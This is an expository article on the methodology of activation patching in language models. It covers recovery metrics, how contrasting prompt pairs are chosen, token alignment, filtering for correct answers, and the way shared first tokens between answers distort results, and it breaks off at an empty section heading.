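# Controls and validity checks in activation patching experiments on language models

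## What an activation patching experiment does and what it is meant to show

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a language model are responsible for a particular answer. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves some of the numbers it computes, and pastes them into the model's run on a second prompt. If the answer to the second prompt then moves towards the answer to the first, the researcher concludes that the pasted numbers carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts. A claim that a particular place in the model carries or computes a particular piece of information is called a localisation.

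Activation patching is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that people can understand. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) consider activation patching and its derivatives the field's standard tool for deciding which components matter. Researchers also use the names causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation, sometimes for the general method and sometimes for one variant of it.

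### The parts of the model that a patch can reach

A language model reads text as tokens, vocabulary units that may be whole words or fragments. Models differ in how they split words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a patching tool for non-experts, notes that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The values it computes along the way are its activations.

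The residual stream is the running vector at one token position. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) to this vector, so what an early layer wrote remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the last word can read from the vector at "Tower". A head can read only from its own position and earlier ones. MLPs process each position separately.

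After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit doesn't change them. Each run produces one token, so for a longer answer the model appends that token to the text and runs again.

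A site is the layer, token position and component that a researcher patches. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise starting with the whole residual stream at a layer and position before moving to finer components such as single heads.

### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If a researcher copies activations from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run, the Eiffel Tower prompt is the source prompt and the Colosseum prompt is the target prompt.

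1. In the source run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". The researcher's code stores the activations at all the sites of interest.
2. In the target run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" with nothing altered and predicts "Rome". The researcher records the logits as a baseline.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again. When the computation reaches the chosen site, the code discards the activation that the model has just computed there and puts the stored one in its place. Everything downstream then runs as usual on the altered value.

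In the patched run, the input is still the Colosseum sentence, but one vector comes from another run. Everything the model computed before the patch, and everything at the other positions in the same layer, still comes from the Colosseum sentence.

Lincroft and colleagues use a version of this example in which the target prompt ends in "the city of". They copy the residual stream at "Tower" in layer 20, and the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris". But when they convert that same vector directly into vocabulary scores, as if the model had to answer at that point, "France" comes first and "Paris" third. Since "Paris" was not already the top candidate, later layers may well have worked out the city from something else in the vector.

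Each patched run tests one site, so researchers sweep across many. For a six-token prompt in a twelve-layer model, patching the residual stream at every layer and position takes 72 runs, and researchers usually plot the results as a grid with one coloured cell per site. Parts of that grid follow from the architecture alone. Both prompts open with "The", and the first position cannot attend to later tokens, so its activations are identical in the two runs and patching them has no effect. At the last position after the last layer, only the conversion into logits remains, so patching the residual stream there must switch the output completely to the source answer, however the model processes landmarks.

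Using a second prompt instead of deleting an activation gives the experimenter more control over what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that the model's activations on the Colosseum prompt hold many facts, such as that the sentence is English, that it states where something is, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Setting an activation to zero disrupts whichever of these it carries. Replacing it with its counterpart from another English sentence about a landmark's location should change only the landmark and leave the shared facts in place. For the same reason, Heimersheim and Nanda limit any conclusion to the kind of prompts the experimenter ran.

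### Recovery

Whether "Paris" overtakes "Rome" is a crude measure, because a patch can shift the balance a long way without tipping it. Researchers therefore often score each run by its logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and report the effect of a patch as recovery:

recovery = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Each term is the logit difference in the run of that name. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and a recovery of 1 means the patched run has the same logit difference as the source run. Zhang and Nanda normalise their results this way, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, uses the same fraction.

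With invented numbers, the calculation goes like this:

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Target | 9 | 15 | −6 |
| Patched | 13 | 12 | 1 |

Recovery is (1 − (−6)) / (4 − (−6)), which is 0.7. The two answers tie when the logit difference is 0, which in this example happens at a recovery of 0.6. A patch with a recovery of 0.5 would close half the gap, but the model would still answer "Rome".

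Recovery looks like a proportion but has no fixed bounds. It is negative when a patch pushes the model further from the source answer. It becomes unstable when the source and target runs score almost alike, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) plots raw logit differences for a control with scrambled input, because this instability would have turned tiny fluctuations into enormous percentages.

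High recovery values can come from a fault in the code. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that StableLM-2 1.6B showed average recovery of at least 1 in every layer, including the earliest, and 1.38 in a control condition. The researchers attributed this to an invalid patch and excluded the model. They argued partly that recovery cannot legitimately exceed 1. That seems too strict, because Heimersheim and Nanda describe how an analysis can appear to recover more than the full performance by leaving out components that work against the right answer. Full recovery at every layer is better evidence of a fault, because it doesn't single out any layer.

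### The indirect object identification task

Many patching experiments use a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI), which comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). John's first and second mentions are labelled S1 and S2. A simple rule solves the task: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

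Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filled with random single-token names, places and objects. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one averaged 3.56, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, because much of the rest went to words that were neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it requires the right name to beat the entire vocabulary and not just the other name.

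The task has stayed in use partly because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and Wang and colleagues described in unusual detail how GPT-2 small does it. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some of these detect that a name has occurred before, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group of "name mover" heads copies the remaining name to the output. Two heads make the right answer less likely. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over the copying. Later researchers have treated this account as close to a known answer and checked methods against it.

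IOI also makes it easy to build pairs of prompts. Zhang and Nanda replace the second "John" with "Mary", which changes the right answer to "John" but keeps the task the same. Another option is to replace John, Mary and John with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and there is no longer a single right answer.

### Denoising and noising

In the pair with three unrelated names, one prompt produces the behaviour under study and the other does not. Researchers call the prompt that produces it clean and the other corrupted, whether they corrupt it by swapping words or by adding random noise to the token vectors. They copy activations from a "source" prompt into a "target" prompt, and either the clean or the corrupted prompt can be the source.

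Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the model needs the original activation to maintain the behaviour. Recovery as defined above always measures movement towards the source, so under noising a value of 1 means that the patch has fully replaced the clean answer. In the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum example, either prompt can be the clean one, and Zhang and Nanda ran their factual pairs both ways.

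Heimersheim and Nanda stress that sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that denoising and noising estimate different causal quantities. Readers therefore have to check which one a paper used. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe noising as the current default for ranking components.

### From "the answer changed" to "the information is here"

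According to Lincroft and colleagues, if the patched output shifts towards the source answer, the copied activation was sufficient to produce that answer in the context of the target prompt. The localisation claim that "the information about the landmark is at this layer and position" is stronger, and inferring it from a changed answer requires six premises. Each premise can fail while the plot still looks convincing, because the plot shows one number per site, and that number is calculated the same way whether or not the premises hold.

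1. The prompts differ only in the property to be located. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum stand in different cities, but also in different countries, and they are different kinds of building. A site that carries "France", or merely the identity of the monument, can turn "Rome" into "Paris" just as well as a site that carries the city.

2. Each answer to be told apart has its own first token. "Paris" and "Rome" normally pose no difficulty here. "New York" and "New Orleans" normally both begin with "New", and a researcher who counts "New" as a success for one city will count the other city's answers too.

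3. The score tracks the model's preference between the answers. Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that raises the logits of all names. Patching it could make "Mary" more probable without favouring Mary over John in the least, which is one reason why they recommend the logit difference over probability.

4. The first token stands for the whole answer. This is safe for IOI, where the answer is one token long by design. It already fails for some models on a task in which the model has to supply the last two digits of a year: Vaidvanathan and colleagues left Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 out of that comparison because these models do not produce the two digits as one token. For behaviour such as following an instruction, *Weight Patching* (2026) treats scores on single tokens as often too narrow to settle whether the model has formed and kept up the relevant internal state.

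5. The copied content causes the change, and not the mere disturbance of pasting something in. Take the invented figures again. A patch that wrecked the computation and left all logits equal would move the logit difference from −6 to 0, for a recovery of 0.6, with no information about the Eiffel Tower involved. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of exactly this weakness in the logit difference. Even an intact activation may not fit its new surroundings, a possibility that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists among the ways in which a patch can mislead.

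6. The effect belongs to the patched site. The residual stream at layer 20 contains the sum of what all earlier layers wrote at that position, so a large effect there is compatible with layer 5 having done the work. Patching a single head avoids that problem and brings in another. The residual stream carries information from the target prompt past the head to later layers, and the size of the measured effect can depend on what arrives by that route as well as on the head.

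## What the two prompts of a pair may differ in

Copying an activation from one run to the other changes nothing if the activation is the same in both. Patching can therefore only detect parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that respond differently to Merkel and Biden. It will miss components that detect that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country. These components do the same thing in both runs, so patching them has no effect, even though the model may well need them to answer.

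A patch also transfers every difference between the prompts that the site encodes, including ones the experimenter didn't intend. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in country, local language and kind of building as well as city. A more closely matched pair rules out some of these differences. The Colosseum and the Uffizi are both in Italy, so patching a site that encodes only the country can't change the answer from "Rome" to "Florence".

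Two prompts that differ in as little as possible form a minimal pair. One of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples pairs "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of", which changes only the requested attribute. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the two runs are identical until "city" or "country". A patch can therefore have an effect only at that word and the final "of", and not at the landmark's tokens, which carried the answer in the Eiffel Tower example. Patching between the Colosseum prompt and its Italian translation would instead trace the language of the sentence, while the model may recall the location in the same way in both versions.

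Two pairs of prompts can have the same right answers and still trace different things. The character-counting study *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* starts from "The number of a's in apple is", where the answer is 1. One set of pairs changes the word, for example to "ada", and another changes the letter, for example to "p". Both changes make the right answer 2. Changing the word traces what the model knows about it, while changing the letter traces which letter the model has to count. Changing "apple" to "ada" also shortens the word from five letters to three, so a site that only tracks length would also respond.

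*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, swaps either the symbol of the correct option or its content, and notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". An attention head may matter for one of these changes but not the other. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore fixes the second prompt for every example in advance, because two methods could otherwise get different scores just from tracing different changes.

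*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses two contrasts on a single task. The model sees a few three-word examples of a rule and has to complete another. Under the rule ABA the third word repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The first contrast varies the rule and keeps the answer fixed. For example, the answer is "dog" both for "dog, cat" under ABA and for "cat, dog" under ABB. This contrast identifies heads that determine the rule. The second contrast keeps the rule fixed and varies the answer, which identifies heads that retrieve the word.

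Wessel acknowledges that a contrast between two rules may miss early heads that serve both. In Gemma 2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, copying the outputs of the identified heads from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. The model reaches 99% when the prompt itself has ten examples, and Wessel thinks the missing heads probably explain the gap.

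### Replacing words or adding noise

An experimenter can also do without a second prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) produced the corrupted run for its denoising patches by adding Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) to the vectors of the subject's tokens, such as "Eiffel Tower". This method works on any prompt that has a subject, but the difference between the two runs can't be stated in words, because the noise both hides which landmark the sentence is about and gives the model vectors that correspond to no word.

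Zhang and Nanda compared this method with token replacement on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts, where the two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers. They corrupted each prompt once by replacing its subject with the other prompt's subject, and once by adding noise with three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. Then they restored the clean MLP outputs at the subject's last token, a few neighbouring layers at a time.

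Under noise, the effects formed a clear peak around layer 16, in line with the 2022 claim that MLPs in the early-middle layers recall facts. Under replacement, the peak hardly stood out. It was 2 to 5 times higher under noise, depending on how many layers were restored together. Someone who ran only the noise experiment would have reported a well-localised process, which the replacement results support much less strongly.

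There is no independent account of where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, so the comparison can't show which plot is more accurate. Indirect object identification (IOI) is more useful because Wang and colleagues had already described its circuit in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise to its vector. On the original prompts, the name mover heads placed 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After replacement, they worked as before, with the roles of the two names swapped. Under noise, they placed 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other.

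That split is weak evidence of damage by itself, because a model that lacks information about which name occurs twice has no basis for favoring either. Restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads is a stronger test. These heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, so restoring them should repair the answer. Recovery was 1.04 after replacement but only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda speculate that noise also feeds other corrupted information into the name movers, which the restored heads can't correct.

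They also found that noise reversed the apparent role of head 10 in layer 0, which normally helps by detecting that "John" has occurred before. Under noise, the head counted as harmful to the right answer by two of their three scores, and the third showed a weaker effect in the same direction. The head takes the noised vector as direct input, and its usual attention from the second "John" to the first had largely disappeared.

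Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and say they do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory or overly inflated. Noise also doesn't always produce the more concentrated result. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacement produced up to 4 times stronger concentration, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. When the task was to complete a year ("The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17"), the two methods picked out mostly different heads in GPT-2 small, and those found by replacement agreed better with earlier work. The experiments show that the choice of corruption can change the result, but they don't provide a way to predict how. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever possible, and noise only when no comparable word exists or the tokens can't be aligned.

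*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* checked whether its results depended on the form of the noise. It tried noise that matched the mean and covariance of real token vectors, and noise drawn evenly from a fixed range. Both were strong enough for tracing, although the second had smaller effects. These checks compare one kind of noise with another, so they don't address the disagreement between noise and replacement. The strength of the noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with only slightly less noise than the 2022 work used, the model can find the right answer despite the corruption, which leaves nothing for a patch to restore.

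Researchers still use noise. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it, at the original strength, to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead proposes removing the subject by substituting a constant chosen to harm the model's predictions as little as possible. It reports more precise localisation than with noise, and sometimes a visible effect from a single layer, where noise produces only very small effects. Without an independent account of where the facts are, though, it is unclear whether a narrower peak is more accurate.

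### Which word to change

When a prompt has several important words, experimenters also have to choose which of them to change. Heimersheim and Nanda list ways of changing the names in an IOI sentence and what each change can trace. The original names are John, Mary and John, in that order, and the right answer is "Mary".

| Names in the second prompt | Right answer | What a patch can trace |
|---|---|---|
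| John, Alice, John | Alice | The names themselves |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | Which name is the indirect object, but not its position |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| John, Mary, Alice | None | That a name occurs twice at all |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | All components relevant to the task |

For a first exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda advise small changes between the two prompts, which help to narrow down what each component tracks. Small changes also make denoising more sensitive, since restoring one component is more likely to be enough to recover the behaviour when little else has changed. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the measured effect of a site also depends less on the state of the rest of the model when the prompts are closely similar. To confirm a finished explanation, Heimersheim and Nanda instead advise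 a wide set of prompts that varies everything the explanation mentions.

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice matters. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", as in the third row, and scored the runs by logit difference, they found only one of the three name movers but three of the four S-inhibition heads. Next they replaced the first two names with unrelated ones and left the second "John" alone, so that the names read, say, Alice, Bob and John. Now the logit difference picked out all three name movers and none of the S-inhibition heads. (With probability as the score, replacement again found only one name mover.)

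The S-inhibition heads probably drop out of the results because they work by shifting the name movers' attention away from one of the names, and redirecting attention cannot produce "Mary" in a sentence about Alice, Bob and John. Patching in a name mover's output from the original run does restore the answer, because that output already contains "Mary".

Zhang and Nanda give a similar explanation. Changing the second "John" traces which name is the indirect object or where it stands, while changing the first two names in place traces where the model processes the names. They recommend trying several changes whenever the task allows. Someone who ran only one of these sweeps would conclude that an important group of heads plays little or no part in the task.

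### Lining up the tokens

The code also has to specify where the copied activation goes. In the simplest case, it takes the vector at the fourth token of the source prompt and writes it at the fourth token of the target prompt. If each prompt starts with "The", and the landmark's name takes two tokens in the source and four in the target, then the fourth token is "is" in the source and part of the landmark's name in the target. A patch there would disrupt the model's computation without testing anything about landmarks.

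The easiest solution is to use only pairs of equal token length, as Zhang and Nanda did for their factual prompts. For arithmetic, they drew the numbers from 1 to 250, or from 1 to 23 for multiplication, because larger numbers split into several tokens. Wessel used only single-token words and checked that every prompt had the expected length. Each restriction also limits the result. Zhang and Nanda's findings about addition, for example, come only from small numbers.

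The main question in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) is how language models sometimes answer correctly when part of the prompt is damaged. Garg and Beck damaged prompts by deleting words, replacing them, scrambling their spelling or inserting irrelevant sentences. Deletions and insertions change the number of tokens, so in the pretrained models they could patch only the prompts with replaced or misspelt words. In those prompts, the effects began at the damaged words and moved to undamaged positions in later layers. The patching experiments don't cover deletion, which was one of the two most harmful kinds of damage.

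The need to keep token positions aligned can affect which model researchers study. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied where in a model short-term outcomes are weighed against long-term ones. They chose Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 partly because it answers without first writing out its reasoning, which would vary in length from run to run and shift the positions of all later tokens. Their result therefore concerns one small non-reasoning model.

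*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) patches smaller reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek R1. It divides each prompt into segments and pads the shorter version of each segment to the length of the longer one. The padding alone can change the model's answer. To limit this effect, the study discards samples whose logit difference exceeds 5 in either direction after padding.

Another approach is to match tokens by their role in the sentence instead of their position number. Wessel copied activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with only one, matching the third word of an example to the third word of the other example and the end of one prompt to the end of the other. This method cannot test every head when the second prompt contains no examples. One group of heads writes to the third word of each example, so Wessel could not test those heads on prompts that had no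 such word to receive their output.

Researchers face a related problem when they average results over many pairs, because the fifth token may be a name in one pair and a verb in the next. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two established solutions. Researchers can generate all prompts from one template, so that each position has the same role in every prompt (full alignment), or track only a few key tokens, such as the five that Wang and colleagues marked in their IOI sentences (partial alignment). The paper's own method labels stretches of text by role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, and adds up the effects within each stretch. This makes pairs of different lengths comparable, but the two prompts within a pair must still line up token by token, because the calculation subtracts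 one prompt's activations from the other's at each token.

Ignoring positions altogether can distort the results, because positive and negative effects at different positions can cancel when added up. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections between components of GPT-2 small on IOI by their estimated effects. The top 1% of connections by summed effect differed by 17.1% from the top 1% based on absolute values, whereas rankings from different subsets of the data differed by 3.9%.

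### Requiring correct answers to both prompts

A well-matched pair is of little use if the model can't do the task. If the model gets the source prompt wrong, its activations may not contain the information the experimenter wants to find. If it gets the target prompt wrong, there may be no correct answer for the patch to change. Experimenters therefore usually keep only pairs in which the unpatched model answers both prompts correctly. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), which studies models that reason in internal vectors instead of written text, keeps only examples that the model first answers correctly, so that the clean run is a valid point of comparison. When the corrupted run uses Gaussian noise or three unrelated names, it has no right answer, so the requirement can apply only to the clean run.

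Some papers use a weaker filter than this rule. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) checks only the prompt whose run it then alters. That typically keeps 90–98% of pairs for IOI and for a gendered-pronoun task, but only 57–77% for a year-completion task, which the models do less well. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* requires the clean run to favour the right answer and to score at least 0.5 higher than the corrupted run. A pair that scores 3 on the clean run and 2 on the corrupted run passes, although the model prefers the same answer to both prompts. Such a pair can still show which sites strengthen the preference, but it cannot show that a patch switches the answer.

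Requiring that the model know the answer may leave almost no prompts for a weak model. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 781 million parameters with several parallel residual streams. To trace how it recalls facts, they used CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts from the 2022 work on noise. The model passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 prompts, or about 0.3%. They therefore measured how far each patch moved the model's whole set of output probabilities instead of scoring correct answers. This let them include prompts whose answers the model doesn't know, but a large shift in the probabilities shows only that a site affects the prediction, not that it helps to recall a fact.

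Even when enough prompts pass the filter, the result applies to prompts of that kind, which may not be typical. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that prompts a model answers confidently tend to give sharper localisation. Lower confidence alone might therefore have explained why masked diffusion models showed a weaker peak than models that write from left to right. To check this, the study grouped the facts by the probability that each model gave the right answer, and the peak remained weaker in every group. Most experiments that filter prompts could add this check with little extra work.

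A model can also arrive at correct answers in different ways. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has memorised the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. They re-examined the 1,209 prompts behind the 2022 conclusion about MLPs, all of which GPT-2 XL answers correctly. The model probably relied on such a shortcut in 510 of them, and 365 were about subjects so obscure that it had probably not memorised the answer.

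Saynova and colleagues then built separate sets of prompts for memorised facts, shortcuts and guesses, and a fourth set of ordinary text that doesn't call for a fact. They counted a fact as memorised if the correct answer ranked among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases, the subject was well known and there was no sign of a shortcut. Only 191 facts met these conditions for GPT-2 XL. The results for memorised facts confirmed that the middle MLP layers are important. For shortcuts and guesses, late MLP layers at the last token of the prompt were critical. A sample filtered only for correctness mixes these cases, so its average plot may not describe any of them well. The middle layers also mattered for the ordinary text, so an effect there doesn't by itself show that the model is recalling a fact.

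Newer work still has this problem. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) keeps only CounterFact prompts that have one-token answers and sufficient margins in the clean and noised runs. Its example of a fact is that Virginia State Route 33 is in Virginia. A margin filter keeps this prompt if the model is confident enough, whether the model recalled something about the road or repeated the first word of its name.

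## Distinct first tokens and non-overlapping answers

Even when the model answers both prompts correctly, the experimenter has to be able to tell the two answers apart. Most patching experiments score only the first token the model predicts after the prompt. If the source and target answers begin with the same token, that score can't show which one the model is giving.

To avoid this, the two answers must begin with different tokens. A model can also give the same answer as a synonym, a translation or a variant spelling, so experimenters often accept a set of answers for each prompt. In that case, no answer in one set may begin with the same token as an answer in the other.

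A pair can meet the first condition and fail the second. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models translate single words, accepts "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" as French words for a shop. Suppose the other answer is "bouteille" (bottle). An experimenter who compares only "magasin" and "bouteille" would keep the pair, because the two words begin differently. But the tokenizer might split both "boutique" and "bouteille" after "bout". If the model then gives "bout" a probability of 0.6, the code adds 0.6 to both the shop score and the bottle score.

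To keep answers from overlapping, Dumas and colleagues define each answer as a set of starting tokens and let no two of the sets they compare share a token. A concept's score in a given language is the total probability of its starting tokens. For "nuage", the French word for cloud, the starting token is "nu". Synonyms for the same concept may share a token because they count towards the same answer.

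Dumas and colleagues took their synonyms from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, where earlier work had used translations by GPT-4. Wider sets make the score more sensitive. If only "magasin" counted as a shop, a patch that made the model output "boutique" would look like a failure. But every extra synonym adds another chance of a collision. They give an example with six sets, for two concepts in Italian, Chinese and English, which makes 15 pairs of sets. If any two tokens from different sets had a 1% chance of being the same, independently of the rest, 14% of prompt pairs would contain a collision with one starting token per set, and 74% would with three. Real collisions are not independent, and Chinese words rarely collide with Italian ones, so these figures only illustrate how fast the problem grows.

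### How one collision can hide an effect or invent one

Suppose the source prompt is "The Statue of Liberty is in", the target prompt is "The Lotus Temple is in", and the model answers "New York" and "New Delhi", both of which start with the token "New".

The answers "New Delhi" and "New York" both start with "New", so their first-token logit difference subtracts the logit of "New" from itself. The result is 0 in the source run, the target run and every patched run, so the experimenter misses the effect even if patching some site changes the full answer from "New Delhi" to "New York". Computing recovery doesn't help, because its numerator and denominator are both 0.

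Another experimenter counts a patch as successful if the model's top prediction is the first token of the source answer. That token is "New", which the model already predicts on the target prompt without a patch, so the experimenter wrongly reports an effect at every site where patching doesn't change the answer. These sites include the opening "The", where a patch can't have any effect.

Either mistake is easy to notice in a single pair but much harder to notice in an average over hundreds of pairs. Suppose a share *c* of the pairs collide. Each colliding pair has a logit difference of 0, so including these pairs multiplies the average logit difference by 1 − *c* in all three runs. Recovery calculated from those averages stays correct, because the factor cancels. Recovery calculated pair by pair is undefined for the colliding pairs. If the code adds a small constant to the denominator to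 avoid dividing by zero, it records a recovery of 0 for these pairs, which lowers the average recovery.

Counting first-token matches pushes the result up instead. Let *p* be the true change rate, the share of pairs in which patching a given site really does switch the answer to the source answer. The colliding pairs always count as successes, and the others succeed at the rate *p*:

observed rate = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

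At an inert site, where *p* is 0, the observed rate equals *c*, so if 10% of the pairs collide, the plot shows a 10% success rate there.

| True change rate | Observed if 10% of pairs collide | Observed if 30% collide |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 28% | 44% |
| 50% | 55% | 65% |
| 80% | 82% | 86% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

These illustrative numbers depend on three assumptions. First, the patched model always outputs either the source answer or the target answer, so it always produces the shared token on a colliding pair. A patch that breaks the computation could make the model output something else, which would make the inflation smaller. Second, the true change rate is the same for colliding pairs as for other pairs. Third, a first-token match is reliable whenever the two answers begin with different tokens.

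Under these assumptions, the error is largest where the true effect is smallest. The same pairs collide at every site, so collisions compress the differences between sites without moving the peak. An experimenter who only wants to find the most important layer may still get the right answer. Collisions cause more serious errors when the experimenter counts every site above a threshold such as 5% as involved, or compares two sets of prompts with different collision rates.

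An experimenter can measure the problem by scoring the unpatched target runs as if they were patched. Nothing from the source prompt has entered them, so the success rate should be 0. If it is 10%, about 10% of the pairs probably collide. The formula could then correct an observed rate of 37% to (0.37 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 30%. Removing the colliding pairs is safer because it doesn't depend on the formula's assumptions.

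### Words with the same spelling in two languages

Collisions are especially likely when the experimenter checks which language an answer is in. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) copied activations from English prompts into prompts in other languages and checked, among other things, whether the model gave the source answer in the language of the target prompt or the target answer in English. Neither check works for an answer such as "Asia", which is the same word in English and Spanish.

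Fierro and colleagues therefore require distinct spellings, and what has to be distinct depends on the outcome they are counting. To count the source answer in the target language, they need a source answer whose spelling differs between the two languages. To count the target answer in English, they need the same of the target answer. The number of usable pairs therefore varies by outcome. These are the numbers for XGLM, a multilingual model with 7.5 billion parameters, when both prompts ask for the same kind of fact about different subjects:

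| Language of the target prompt | All pairs | Usable for the source answer in the target language | Usable for the target answer in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 849 | 834 | 759 |
| Vietnamese | 862 | 857 | 836 |
| Turkish | 974 | 961 | 961 |
| Russian | 823 | 821 | 817 |
| Arabic | 829 | 829 | 828 |
| Korean | 995 | 995 | 991 |

For Spanish, the rule removes 1.8% of the pairs for one outcome and 10.6% for the other. Without the rule, a patch that did nothing would seem to produce the target answer in English for 10.6% of the Spanish pairs, because the model's ordinary Spanish answer is spelled like the English one. For Korean, the same mistake would affect 0.4% of the pairs. A reader comparing the two languages might conclude that XGLM keeps Spanish closer to English than it keeps Korean, even though part of the difference came from the spelling of the answers.

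The design determines which outcome loses more pairs. When the prompts shared a subject but asked for different facts about it, the rule kept 284 of the 324 Spanish pairs for the source answer in Spanish and 298 for the target answer in English.

Words with different spellings can still share a first token. For example, a tokenizer could split both "France" and "Francia" after "Fran". Fierro and colleagues describe their rule both as a matter of spelling and as a condition on the predicted token, so it isn't clear whether they compared whole words or first tokens. Only comparing first tokens is enough for a score based on the first token.

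A difference in script helps, but it doesn't guarantee distinct first tokens either. Some tokenizers split characters missing from their vocabulary into bytes, and in UTF-8 the roughly 21,000 characters in the main Chinese block all begin with one of six bytes. Two unrelated Chinese words can therefore have the same first token if both begin with characters missing from the vocabulary.

### Shared digits and articles

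Numbers often share a first token because they share leading digits. If a tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, every year from 1000 to 1999 begins with the token "1". The year-completion task avoids this by ending the prompt in "17", which leaves only the last two digits to predict.

This works if the tokenizer treats those two digits as one token. If it splits them, 46 and 49 again share a first token, "4". A tokenizer that groups digits in threes may split 1746 into "174" and "6", so the "17" at the end of the prompt is no longer a token in the completed year.

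Vaidvanathan and colleagues' year-completion results come only from GPT-2 and Pythia models, because they left out models that don't produce the two digits as one token. Their other tasks also cover Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The same pairs are therefore valid for some models and unusable for others.

Articles cause the same problem as shared digits, since "the Netherlands" and "the Philippines" both begin with "the". Fierro and colleagues add any article or other filler that comes before the answer to the prompt, so that the next token is the first token of the answer.

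The same repair would work for the two cities. If both prompts end in "in New", the model has to predict "York" or "Delhi", which start with different tokens. But the prompts now contain part of the answer, so the model no longer has to distinguish the correct city from all others, and some of the computation the experimenter wanted to locate may be unnecessary. The result is about completing a name that begins with "New", which may or may not involve the same sites as producing the full name.

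### Spaces and capitals

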